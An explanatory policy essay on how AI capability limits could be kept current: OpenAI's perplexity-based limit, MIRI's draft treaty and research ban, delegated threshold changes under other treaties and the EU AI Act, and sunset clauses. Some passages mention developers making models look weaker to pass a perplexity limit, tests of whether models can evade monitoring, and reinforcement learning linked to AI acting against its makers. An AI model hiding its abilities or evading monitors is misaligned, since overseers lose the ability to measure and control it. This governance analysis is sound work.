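### A limit on what the model can do

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with humans. Their two principles, quoted in Downes's (2026) short commentary of the same title, are that the limits should be "evolving" and that progress beyond each capability threshold should require a demonstration that sufficient safeguards are in place. In a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing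 Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman added that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow.

The proposal needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity. Pachocki had made the case for it eight days earlier. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For a sample of N tokens that the model has not seen before,

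log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

A model that correctly predicted every token with certainty would score zero, and worse predictions give higher scores. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on the figures, gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

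As a trigger, a perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a compute limit, because a developer who finds a better training method reaches it sooner. The better method would not bring the developer any closer to a compute limit. The METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase thinks perplexity is a much better measure than compute alone for this reason. A perplexity limit therefore does not need a formula to correct for progress in pre-training.

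A relative limit does need an enforcer. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They write only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair to the proposal as it stands, because a company could announce that its own safeguards were sufficient, but a ceiling that rises only after someone demonstrates better safeguards would be a real restriction.

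Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of perplexity as a basis for a limit. The most serious is that models with nearly equal loss, such as GPT-4o and o3, can have very different capability scores. Faisal reports the same pattern at Anthropic. On the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index of capabilities over time, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140, although their loss is nearly the same. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A falling limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

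Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan argues that a company could change how it trains a model so that the model's loss gets worse but the model is no weaker, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example in which a developer trains an otherwise excellent model never to produce the letter Z. If a Z appeared in the test sample, the model would give it a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity would be infinite, and by this measure it would be the least capable model in the world.

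An auditor would notice that one. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as dividing text into tokens in a new way, or training a model to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps give the model some extra training to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. Keeping test questions secret would not help much, because that precaution is meant to stop developers from making their models look better than they are, as they usually have reason to do, and under a perplexity limit they would want their models to look worse.

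The third objection is the push towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against its makers' intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may have its own reasons for disliking a limit that OpenAI proposed, but Pachocki had already acknowledged the gap. Larsen and colleagues list four problems that Pachocki's own post raises, and advances outside pre-training are one of them. (The others are that scores are hard to compare between companies, that they don't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go.)

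*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) gives a rough estimate of the gap, based on reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this carried over to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over neatly, particularly if a limit left post-training and longer inference as the only ways to improve. Companies would then put more effort into both, so the true slowdown might well be smaller. A perplexity limit therefore also loosens over time, because the models it allows keep getting better.

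Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the limit. They still favour the proposal because a limit with gaps would gain some time and companies could add to it later.

Kaplan would rather measure the finished model. Faisal describes this alternative as combining a general capability score, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. These measures track the danger much more closely than FLOP or perplexity do, but a backstop enforcer relying on them could act only after a dangerous system existed.

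Tests also become outdated as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting their results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly get above 93% without cheating, and a treaty that banned any model scoring 95% would never have banned anything. An index built from many tests lasts longer, but somebody has to keep adding harder ones. METR's evaluators are finding this difficult (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

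### Slowing the research that makes limits wrong

MIRI's draft treaty takes the opposite approach and tries to keep the technology from changing. In the drift formula, this means bringing g, the yearly improvement in training methods, down towards 1. If a research ban cut g from 3 to 1.5, a hundredfold drift would take about eleven years instead of 4.2, and at 1.2 it would take about twenty-five.

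Scher and colleagues give three reasons for the ban. First, steady improvement would otherwise put dangerous training runs within reach of consumer computers. Second, progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty could prepare for a steady threefold improvement, but a jump might come with little warning, and no formula based on past trends would have allowed for it. Third, somebody might get a different approach to AI to work, probably with far less compute than deep learning needs, and the limits would then miss it completely.

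The draft backs up the ban with a whitelist for larger training runs. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP may use only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method in such a run would be evidence of forbidden research. Otherwise inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

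They write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and that they would prefer not to do it. They hope the ban would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field. They also concede that the agreement as a whole would give up beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry, and include measures, such as tracking researchers, that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that racing to build superintelligence is riskier on every count, including the risk of authoritarian rule.

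Unlike the other devices, a ban on research prevents unused discoveries from piling up. Larsen and colleagues call such a buildup an overhang, and it happens when a rule stops companies from using better methods but not from discovering them. A thief could take the unused methods, or a company that broke the rule could apply several years of them at once and return to something near the original trend. Larsen and colleagues would like the perplexity proposal much better if it also restricted progress in pre-training methods.

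The difficulty is deciding what counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, address the related problem of how to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that still works when companies relabel their projects to get round it. They also want it to be narrower than everything an AI company does, which would be the easiest definition, partly so that companies can keep using compute for safety research. In unclear cases, they would rather restrict harmless work than allow useful capabilities work.

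They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a limit on compute, but not for a ban on ideas. One H100 could do the largest of Patel and Han's training runs in about three hours, yet those runs were enough to measure six years of gains. Small experiments would not reveal every useful idea, since some gains appear only at large scale and the treaty would forbid runs of that size. Still, enforcing much of the ban would require watching people, because inspectors could learn little from monitoring the computers.

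AI models may also do some of the research. The draft lets everyone keep using existing models, and it counts only humans among those with the necessary skills. Anthropic is worried enough about AI improving AI that, as Landymore reports, it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop later ones. The rule has the small advantage of not naming a capability level that could go out of date, but a 14-day delay only slows the process. To hold g near 1, a treaty would probably have to restrict what people do with finished models. Scher and colleagues say the same about any AI that can substantially automate AI development.

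A research ban would also make its own failure hard to detect. If most researchers obeyed it, lawful models would stop improving and g would appear to be close to 1. Meanwhile, a secret laboratory could improve its methods threefold a year, and the public record would not show that the compute limit had become too loose for it.

### Someone still chooses

Each of these devices replaces later votes with a decision at the start. Somebody has to pick the rate in the formula, the size of the enforcer's lead, the sample of text for measuring perplexity, or the methods on the whitelist. A bad choice may be harder to spot than an outdated fixed number, because the limit changes every year and so looks current. The threefold formula would make the limit a hundred times stricter after 4.2 years, but the limit could still be far too lax if progress had been faster than the formula assumed.

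People who have thought carefully about these schemes mostly expect someone to correct them. Larsen and colleagues worry little about gaming, partly because they hope companies would amend the standard as problems came to light. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body maintains the whitelist, and methods invented later can be added only with its approval.

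## Letting a technical body change the numbers

The technical body in MIRI's draft treaty maintains a whitelist. It can also change the treaty's compute limits, which is an example of delegated updating.

To keep a law like Kaplow's list of poisons up to date, a legislature usually starts by writing a purpose into it, such as that nobody may release hazardous substances into the water supply. It then names the details that may change, such as the substances on the list and the grams a factory may release each day. It also names who may change them, perhaps an environmental agency, and on what grounds. Last, it keeps a way to object to a change and stop it. Lawyers call the legislature the principal and the agency its delegate. Under a treaty, the principals are the member states.

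Changing anything outside the list of changeable details requires a formal amendment to the law. In the European Union, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains in *Companion legislation*, lawmakers may delegate only "non-essential elements" of an act. It isn't obvious what counts as non-essential when a rule authorises force. If states may bomb a data centre for exceeding a compute threshold, whoever sets that technical-looking number helps decide which data centres they may bomb.

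### Adding nerve agents to a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans every toxic chemical made or kept for use as a weapon. It also has three schedules, which list particular chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1, which covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use. No country may hold more than a tonne of these in total.

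Article XV of the convention has one procedure for amendments and a lighter one for technical changes. An amendment needs a majority of all members at a special conference, with no votes against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. Changes to the schedules always go through the lighter procedure. Any member can propose a change. The Director-General of the organisation that runs the convention evaluates the proposal, and an Executive Council of 41 states makes a recommendation within 90 days. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects in the following 90 days, the change passes. It binds all members 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

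Silence therefore counts as consent, so a proposal can pass even when most governments have no strong opinion about the molecule. A single objection sends the question to the next conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus.

This procedure was first tested on the schedules after somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The schedules did not list Novichoks, so on 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them to Schedule 1. The Council recommended this on 14 January 2019, the last day allowed. Russia objected. Its own proposal failed to win the Council's support in February.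 After further negotiation, the conference adopted both the joint proposal and a revised version of Russia's by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

That is 600 days from the first proposal, about 240 more than it would have taken without Russia's objection. This is a fairly good result, considering that the country under suspicion had the same right to object as everyone else. The final list was also longer than the original proposal, because Russia's version added another class of nerve agents.

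In 600 days, a compute limit would become about six times too loose if training methods improved threefold a year, and 44 times too loose if they improved tenfold a year. Even if nobody objected to a correction, the limit would be three to ten times too loose by the time the correction took effect.

The delay before anyone proposed a change was much longer. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet programme, published structures for these agents in 2008, and no government tried to list them until somebody had used one. Governments may have been reluctant to draw attention to the recipes. An AI treaty would have a similar problem, since suddenly restricting a training method would reveal that it works.

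The outdated list did limited damage in this case because the general ban already covered Novichoks. Poisoning people with one was illegal in 2018 even though Schedule 1 did not list them. The missing entries did weaken the system of declarations and inspections.

### Old substances and new ones

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has no such general ban. It limits the production and consumption of only the substances it lists, so it treats tightening the limit on a listed substance very differently from adding a new substance to the list.

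Governments can tighten an existing limit through what the protocol calls an adjustment. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. A member then proposes an adjustment at least six months before one of the yearly meetings. If the meeting can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the official notice. It applies to every member, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

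Governments tightened the limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-destroying substances, from a 50% cut to a near-total ban without anyone having to ratify a new treaty. The 1987 text required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. An adjustment in 1990 required them to stop by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996.

Adding a substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Countries used both procedures at the 1990 meeting in London. The adjustments took effect in a little over eight months, while the amendment, which added substances such as carbon tetrachloride, took more than two years.

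The Kigali Amendment also had to take the slower route. Industry had replaced many ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to phase down HFCs in October 2016, and the amendment entered into force in January 2019 for the countries that had ratified it by then. The United States joined only in October 2022.

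Ratification made sense here because the Kigali Amendment changed the treaty's purpose as well as its list of substances. Countries that had joined to protect the ozone layer were taking on climate obligations. A technical body that could add any substance it considered harmful could have made that change by itself.

Compute limits have a similar problem. Lowering a limit from 10^24 FLOP to 5 × 10^23 resembles an adjustment. Adding a limit on inference or perplexity, because developers have found a way around the training limit, looks more like adding HFCs. That would need ratification under Montreal's approach, and developers could keep using the workaround in the meantime. The Chemical Weapons Convention can add new chemicals more easily because its members have already agreed to a ban that covers them. MIRI's draft is similar to the Convention in this respect, since its parties promise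 not to develop superintelligence "by any means".

In both older treaties, the experts advise and the governments decide. The governments don't have to ratify a changed limit at home, but no separate official can change one on their behalf. The European Union and the MIRI draft allow that kind of delegation.

### A European number that nobody has changed

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model then counts as one with systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The Commission, the EU's executive, "shall" change this threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

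The European Parliament and the Council of member states keep several checks on the power they delegate to the European Commission. Article 97, in the Commission's updated text of the Act, grants the power for five years from 1 August 2024 and extends it automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. Under *Art 97*, the Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts a change, and notify Parliament and the Council afterwards. They then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three, according to *Article 97 exercise of the delegation*. They can also revoke the power, although changes already in force would remain valid.

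This is quick compared with 600 days, and the Commission describes the Act as "easy and quick to adapt" in *Scope and objectives*. However, the threshold has not changed since lawmakers set it.

Pressure to change the threshold began early. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model trained with relatively little compute, the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the threshold "should be adjusted over time". In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way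 to rebut the presumption. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asked the Commission to quickly raise the threshold to 10^26.

In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included reviewing the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one. He expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

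European Union lawmakers then amended the Act themselves through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. Among other changes, it postpones duties for high-risk AI systems and bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It amends no article between Articles 50 and 56, so the threshold stays the same. The updated Article 97 still lets the Commission change the number, but in early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had done so.

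The full legislative procedure produced a long list of amendments less than eight months after the Commission's proposal, while the faster procedure produced no change to the threshold. The Commission could have changed the threshold in the omnibus, but Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that it preferred to keep the threshold separate from the wider reform.

One reason for the delay may be the lack of a deadline. LexisNexis notes that the Commission can choose when to act if the law doesn't set a date, and Article 51 has only the phrase "when necessary". The omnibus does set a deadline for a different delegated power, which the Commission must use by 2 August 2027 to address overlaps between the AI Act and product safety law.

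Another reason is that people disagree about which way the number should move. Regnier mentioned that many models were probably above the threshold, which is an argument for raising it, and that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, which is an argument for lowering it. Bertuzzi describes the threshold as based on the technology of late 2023. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, a run of 10^25 FLOP in April 2026 matched a run of about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at late-2023 efficiency. To keep covering the same capabilities, the Commission would have had to lower the threshold to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The lobby submission's figure of 10^26 is more than 150 times higher.

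The Act's wording favours the higher figure. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises with the frontier, and a model that was alarming in 2023 can later count as ordinary. *Recital 111* adds that thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risks, but it doesn't specify how much risk is too much. A treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe would need to state a different purpose, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a better model comes out. If the founding text tells the delegate to keep up with the state of the art, following that instruction will mean loosening the limit repeatedly as models improve.

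The Commission also has a reason of its own to prefer a higher threshold, or at least to avoid a lower one, because a higher threshold leaves it fewer models to supervise. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and a lower threshold would give them many more models to supervise.

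Leaving the threshold unchanged has probably done little harm so far. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models, and the main harm is extra paperwork. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, including after an alert from its panel of scientists. But that requires a judgment about each model, and it works because designation imposes duties that a court can review.

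### Thirty days in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues keep their numbers in the treaty's text for clarity, but say a real agreement might leave them out. They compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settles the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also want few states to have a say in changes, so the agreement is easier to adapt.

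Under Article III, the technical body, led by a Director-General, proposes changes to definitions and safeguards. Each member of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can veto them. Article XIII provides for tests of AI models, and reviews of the thresholds use the results.

If waiting for the usual process would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the maximum size of an unmonitored chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days. After that it needs the Council's approval, which either member can refuse.

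| Procedure | Who makes the change | Who can stop it | Time before it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, change to a schedule | The members, on the Executive Council's recommendation | More than a third of those voting, once any member has objected | About a year, or 20 months for Novichoks |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | The meeting of all members | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | About a year or more |
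| AI Act, threshold | The Commission | The Parliament or the Council | Three to six months after adoption |
| MIRI draft, emergency change | The Director-General | The United States or China | None, but it lapses after thirty days without approval |

Suppose a laboratory discovers a way of choosing training data that halves the compute needed to reach any given capability. If the compute needed normally falls threefold each year, this equals a little over seven months of ordinary progress, so the discovery is modest and much smaller than the transformer.

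The most obvious change, lowering the limit on training runs from 10^24 FLOP to 5 × 10^23, may be the least urgent. Any run above 10^22 FLOP can use only methods on the whitelist, so nobody could lawfully use the new method in a large run until the technical body approved it. Inspectors from the United States and China also have to approve each of these runs in writing, and either side can refuse. The old limit still works as well as it did for declared runs that use the old methods.

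The danger comes from the runs that inspectors don't see. Developers need neither approval nor the whitelist for runs below 10^22 FLOP, and a run just under that size would now achieve as much as one of almost 2 × 10^22 FLOP used to. The largest unmonitored cluster, of sixteen H100 chips, could do in one year what used to take two. To restore the old margins, the Director-General would have to halve the approval threshold to 5 × 10^21 FLOP and the cap on unmonitored clusters to eight chips.

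Changing the approval threshold is fairly simple, because it mostly affects runs that have not started. A developer halfway through a newly restricted run can stop and ask for permission. Changing the cluster cap is harder, because it applies to equipment that people already own. Everyone with nine to sixteen chips would be in breach as soon as the change took effect. These owners would have to split up their clusters or move them to a monitored facility, and inspectors would have to find them. Many owners would have barely started when the thirty days ran out, and if the Council then failed to agree, they could undo any changes they had made.

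A larger problem with requiring the Council's approval is that a single member can block the tighter limits. Suppose the laboratory is Chinese and China wants to use its discovery. China can withhold its approval, without having to defend the old limit or win a vote, and the looser limits return on the thirty-first day. The United States could do the same if the laboratory were American. Article III also gives each Council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, which might let a member cancel the change before the thirty days are up.

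Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a country's objection goes to a conference that can outvote it. A council of two can't outvote an objecting member, because a majority of two is both members. Scher and colleagues allow the Council to expand, but all its decisions would still require consensus, so each new member could also block them.

If emergency changes instead stayed in force until the whole Council agreed to repeal them, the Director-General and one power could impose a permanent restriction on the other. Neither power would sign a treaty that allowed this. The thirty-day limit therefore seems necessary to give an official any emergency authority, so that authority can cover a short delay but not a real disagreement.

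### A delegate that does too little or too much

A delegate may not notice that a change is needed. The MIRI draft's tests would be a weak guide to new methods, because the large models available for testing would have been trained with approved ones. The tests wouldn't reveal a breakthrough at a secret laboratory. The Director-General would have to learn about it from informants or intelligence agencies, and so mostly from the United States and China. Each country would have good reason to report the other's discoveries and keep quiet about its own.

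A delegate may also notice that a limit is out of date and still do nothing, as the Commission's record suggests. An official who tightens a limit will immediately get complaints from every company it affects, but nobody can point to the catastrophe the change prevented. Leaving the limit alone usually brings no complaints until something goes wrong, which is too late for a backstop enforcer.

A separate danger is capture, which means gaining control of a rule-changing procedure to serve one's own interest. France and Germany openly asked for a higher threshold, as governments are entitled to do, and the Commission didn't give them one. The MIRI draft makes influence easier because the Council appoints the Director-General for four years, can renew the term once and can recall the appointee at any time. Council members also pay the technical body's regular budget. A Director-General who wanted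 a second term would think carefully before tightening a limit that hurt American or Chinese companies.

Countries outside the Council have no vote on changes and no right to stop one, though the Council may invite some of them to its discussions. An official whom India or France did not choose could outlaw a cluster on its territory overnight. By contrast, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can force a vote, and the Montreal Protocol protects either developing or developed countries from being outvoted as a group. Scher and colleagues accept unequal power because they think it reflects which countries lead in AI. This inequality may be necessary to get the two powers to sign, but it gives other countries a reason to suspect that the technical limits serve those two.

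Finally, a delegate may stretch its remit. Articles III and IV of the MIRI draft put no lower bound on the thresholds. If the Director-General cut the approval threshold to 10^18 FLOP, people would need permission for a training run that one H100 can finish in about seventeen minutes. Scher and colleagues want to avoid policing ordinary computers, but only the Council's veto would prevent such a cut. The draft also lets the technical body "elaborate and modify" the range of dangerous AI activities, and lets the Director-General redraw the boundaries of forbidden research in an emergency. Both powers go well beyond updating a number, because they change what the treaty forbids.

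The technical body can also allow runs above the 10^24 limit for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General", subject to the Council's veto. Some exception of this kind is sensible, but if the United States and China both wanted larger models, they could approve so many exceptions that the limit would have no practical effect.

### What to delegate when the rule authorises force

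Older treaties offer some guidance on which rules a technical body should be able to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a light procedure for changing technical and administrative matters in its annexes, but Article XV excludes the rules on challenge inspections, which one member can demand at another's facilities on short notice. Governments were willing to let a committee add a nerve agent to a list, but they wanted a full amendment before anyone changed the terms on which foreign inspectors could enter their territory. The rules on when a global enforcer may fire missiles into a country should be at least as hard to change.

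That is harder to arrange in the MIRI draft, because its numbers help determine who can be subject to enforcement. When the Director-General lowers a limit, more people fall under the treaty's presumption that unauthorised violators are trying to build superintelligence. They become possible targets of Protective Actions, even though the article on the use of force hasn't changed.

Drafters could weaken the connection by giving a delegate's changes smaller consequences at first. A lower threshold could immediately require developers to report a run, pause it and admit inspectors, but it would support the presumption about superintelligence, and therefore an attack, only after the Council had confirmed the change. This borrows from Heim and Koessler's advice to pair a crude measure with light, reversible requirements. If a developer refused to pause before the Council confirmed the change,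 the new threshold could not justify an attack. The parties could still act on the treaty's general ban if they had other evidence that the project was trying to build superintelligence.

Tightening and loosening could also have different procedures. If the Director-General tightens a limit by mistake, a legitimate project loses some time, but loosening one by mistake could let somebody train a model that nobody can recall. So it makes sense to let a delegate tighten a limit quickly but require the principals' agreement before loosening it. The emergency clause in the MIRI draft isn't explicitly restricted to making limits stricter, though few security risks seem likely to call for looser ones. Quick tightening still carries a risk, because a government that believes its rival has captured the Director-General may see a sudden restriction as the first step towards an attack.

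A cap on the size of each change would reduce that fear. For example, the treaty could let the delegate lower a threshold by at most a factor of three each year without a vote. This would cover the halving in the example and keep up with threefold yearly progress, but it would fall behind tenfold progress and fail badly after a jump the size of the transformer. A wider range would handle more surprises but give a captured delegate more power. The drafters would have to choose the range without knowing how fast methods will improve.

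The case for delegation is strongest for measurement details, such as how to count operations when a chip uses a new number format, or how many of a new company's chips equal one H100. These need frequent updates, and outsiders can check them, but a generous conversion rate could still let one country keep twice as many chips. The case is next strongest for reporting and inspection thresholds. A threshold that can lead directly to an attack shouldn't be left to one official for longer than an emergency lasts. The choice of who may use force, and against what, shouldn't be delegated as a technical detail.

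## Expiry dates and scheduled review

Since August 2024, the European Commission has had the power to change its compute threshold, but it has no deadline for doing so. Drafters can set a deadline with a review clause or a sunset clause. A review clause requires somebody to examine the rule by a set date, and the rule stays in force unless they change it. A sunset clause ends the rule on that date unless somebody renews it.

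Suppose MIRI's draft treaty has been in force for ten years and its Executive Council is split. China wants to keep the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the United States wants to drop it. The Council can act only if both agree. With a review clause, the ban continues unless the Council ends it, so the United States has to offer China something in return for its agreement. With a sunset clause, the ban lapses unless the Council renews it, and China is the one that has to make an offer. The choice of clause therefore shifts bargaining power from one country to the other, even though the limit and the voting rule stay the same.

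### What happens when nobody agrees

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in whether they expire or stay in force when legislators do nothing. Legislators can renew a temporary law or repeal a permanent one, but blocking a proposal is almost always easier than passing one, so whoever prefers the default has the advantage. Elbridge Gerry used this argument in the first United States Congress to defend an expiry date in a tax law. Without one, he said, the president or a single house could keep the tax in force by blocking its repeal.

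Jefferson went much further in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, arguing that every law and constitution should lapse after nineteen years. He reasoned that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation may bind the next. From a French table of mortality, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a law would be gone. He wrote that the power to repeal laws would be just as good as an expiry date if governments always carried out the majority's will, but that factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way.

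Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, in February 1790, that the obstacles that make repeal a weak protection against oppression would also make renewal a weak protection against anarchy. If legislators failed to renew the property laws in time, most property rights would vanish and people would fight over what replaced them. He preferred to assume that people consent to an old law unless they say otherwise. Madison did not oppose every sunset clause, though, since he had proposed the one that Gerry defended.

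A backstop enforcer raises both worries in an extreme form. A sunset clause lets people get rid of an enforcer that has turned oppressive without needing its supporters' agreement, while a review clause protects them from a gap in enforcement. Jefferson's worry is more serious if the enforcer could become a tyranny that nobody can remove, and Madison's is more serious if a single year without enforcement could end civilisation.

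Jefferson proposed that laws expire after nineteen years because he calculated that most of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead by then. That interval has no connection with how fast technology changes. A compute limit can go out of date in two years, while nearly everyone who agreed to it is still alive. So an enforcer's mandate may need a short interval for checking its numerical limits and a much longer one for asking whether people still want an enforcer at all.

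The United States Constitution sets no expiry date for the army, but it allows Congress to fund it for no more than two years at a time. Gersen recounts Alexander Hamilton's defence of this limit. Legislators would have to vote regularly, in front of their constituents, on whether to keep a military force, and the opposition would have regular chances to raise the alarm.

Drafters can also choose a default other than keeping the rule or losing it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the United Nations Security Council lifted sanctions. The deal's "snapback" clause said that sanctions would return thirty days after a participant complained of a serious violation, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution. Had the clause instead required a vote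 to restore them, Russia or China could have blocked it.

A compute treaty could use the same method. If the Council failed to agree by the review date, the limit could tighten automatically, for example by a factor of three, instead of staying the same or expiring. Deadlock would then delay developers somewhat, but dangerous training would still be policed. It would also give a party that wanted tighter limits a strong reason to prevent agreement.

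### Do expiry dates make anyone think again?

Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks. Voters may demand too little before a risk becomes vivid and too much once it frightens them. A law that expires lets legislators respond now and decide later with better information. He thinks this advantage disappears when the first decision is likely to be right, because legislators have to pass the law again to keep it, which gives opponents another chance to defeat it.

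He also expects companies to be more honest with legislators they will meet again, since legislators can punish a misleading answer at the next renewal. That honesty could help regulators set compute limits. Outsiders badly overestimated the training compute of Anthropic's models until the company published figures, and a regulator that had to reset a limit every two years could demand such figures each time. But a company that expected a catastrophe-proof monopoly before the next renewal would have little reason to fear being punished then.

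American experience with expiry dates is mixed. From 1976 onwards, about half the states passed general sunset laws, which required legislators to review agencies periodically or let them end. The reviews took a lot of work, and Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi as concluding that they abolished only trivial regulations. Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. It renewed most of the expiring surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act in 2006, after an intense debate and a three-month extension. It also extended a tax credit for hiring despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on whom employers hired.

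Kysar (2011), a critic of temporary legislation, denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen's own examples partly support this, because Congress ignored the available evidence on the tax credit. An expiry date can force lawmakers to vote, but not to read the evidence first. For an enforcer, a duty to publish tests and compute figures before the vote may matter more than the threat of expiry.

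Expiry dates make some agreements easier to reach, because a rival that would never sign a permanent ban might sign a ten-year one. Gersen calculates what a law is worth to someone by adding up its yearly benefits, with later years counting for less, and burdens can be added up the same way. If a government counts each year 5% less than the one before, the total burden of a ten-year treaty is about 40% of that of a permanent treaty with the same yearly burden.

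### How long to wait between reviews

Reviewing a rule takes time and money, but so does keeping an outdated one. The following illustrative calculation balances the two, though nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Let K be the cost of one review and t the number of years since the last one. Let r be the speed at which technology moves away from the rule. Assume that the yearly loss from a stale rule is c(rt)^2, where c is a constant, so that a small mismatch does little harm and a large one does a great deal. If reviewers meet every τ years and restore the rule to a perfect fit each time, the losses between two reviews add up to c r^2 τ^3/3. Dividing by τ and adding the yearly cost of reviews gives

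average yearly cost = K/τ + c r^2 τ^2/3

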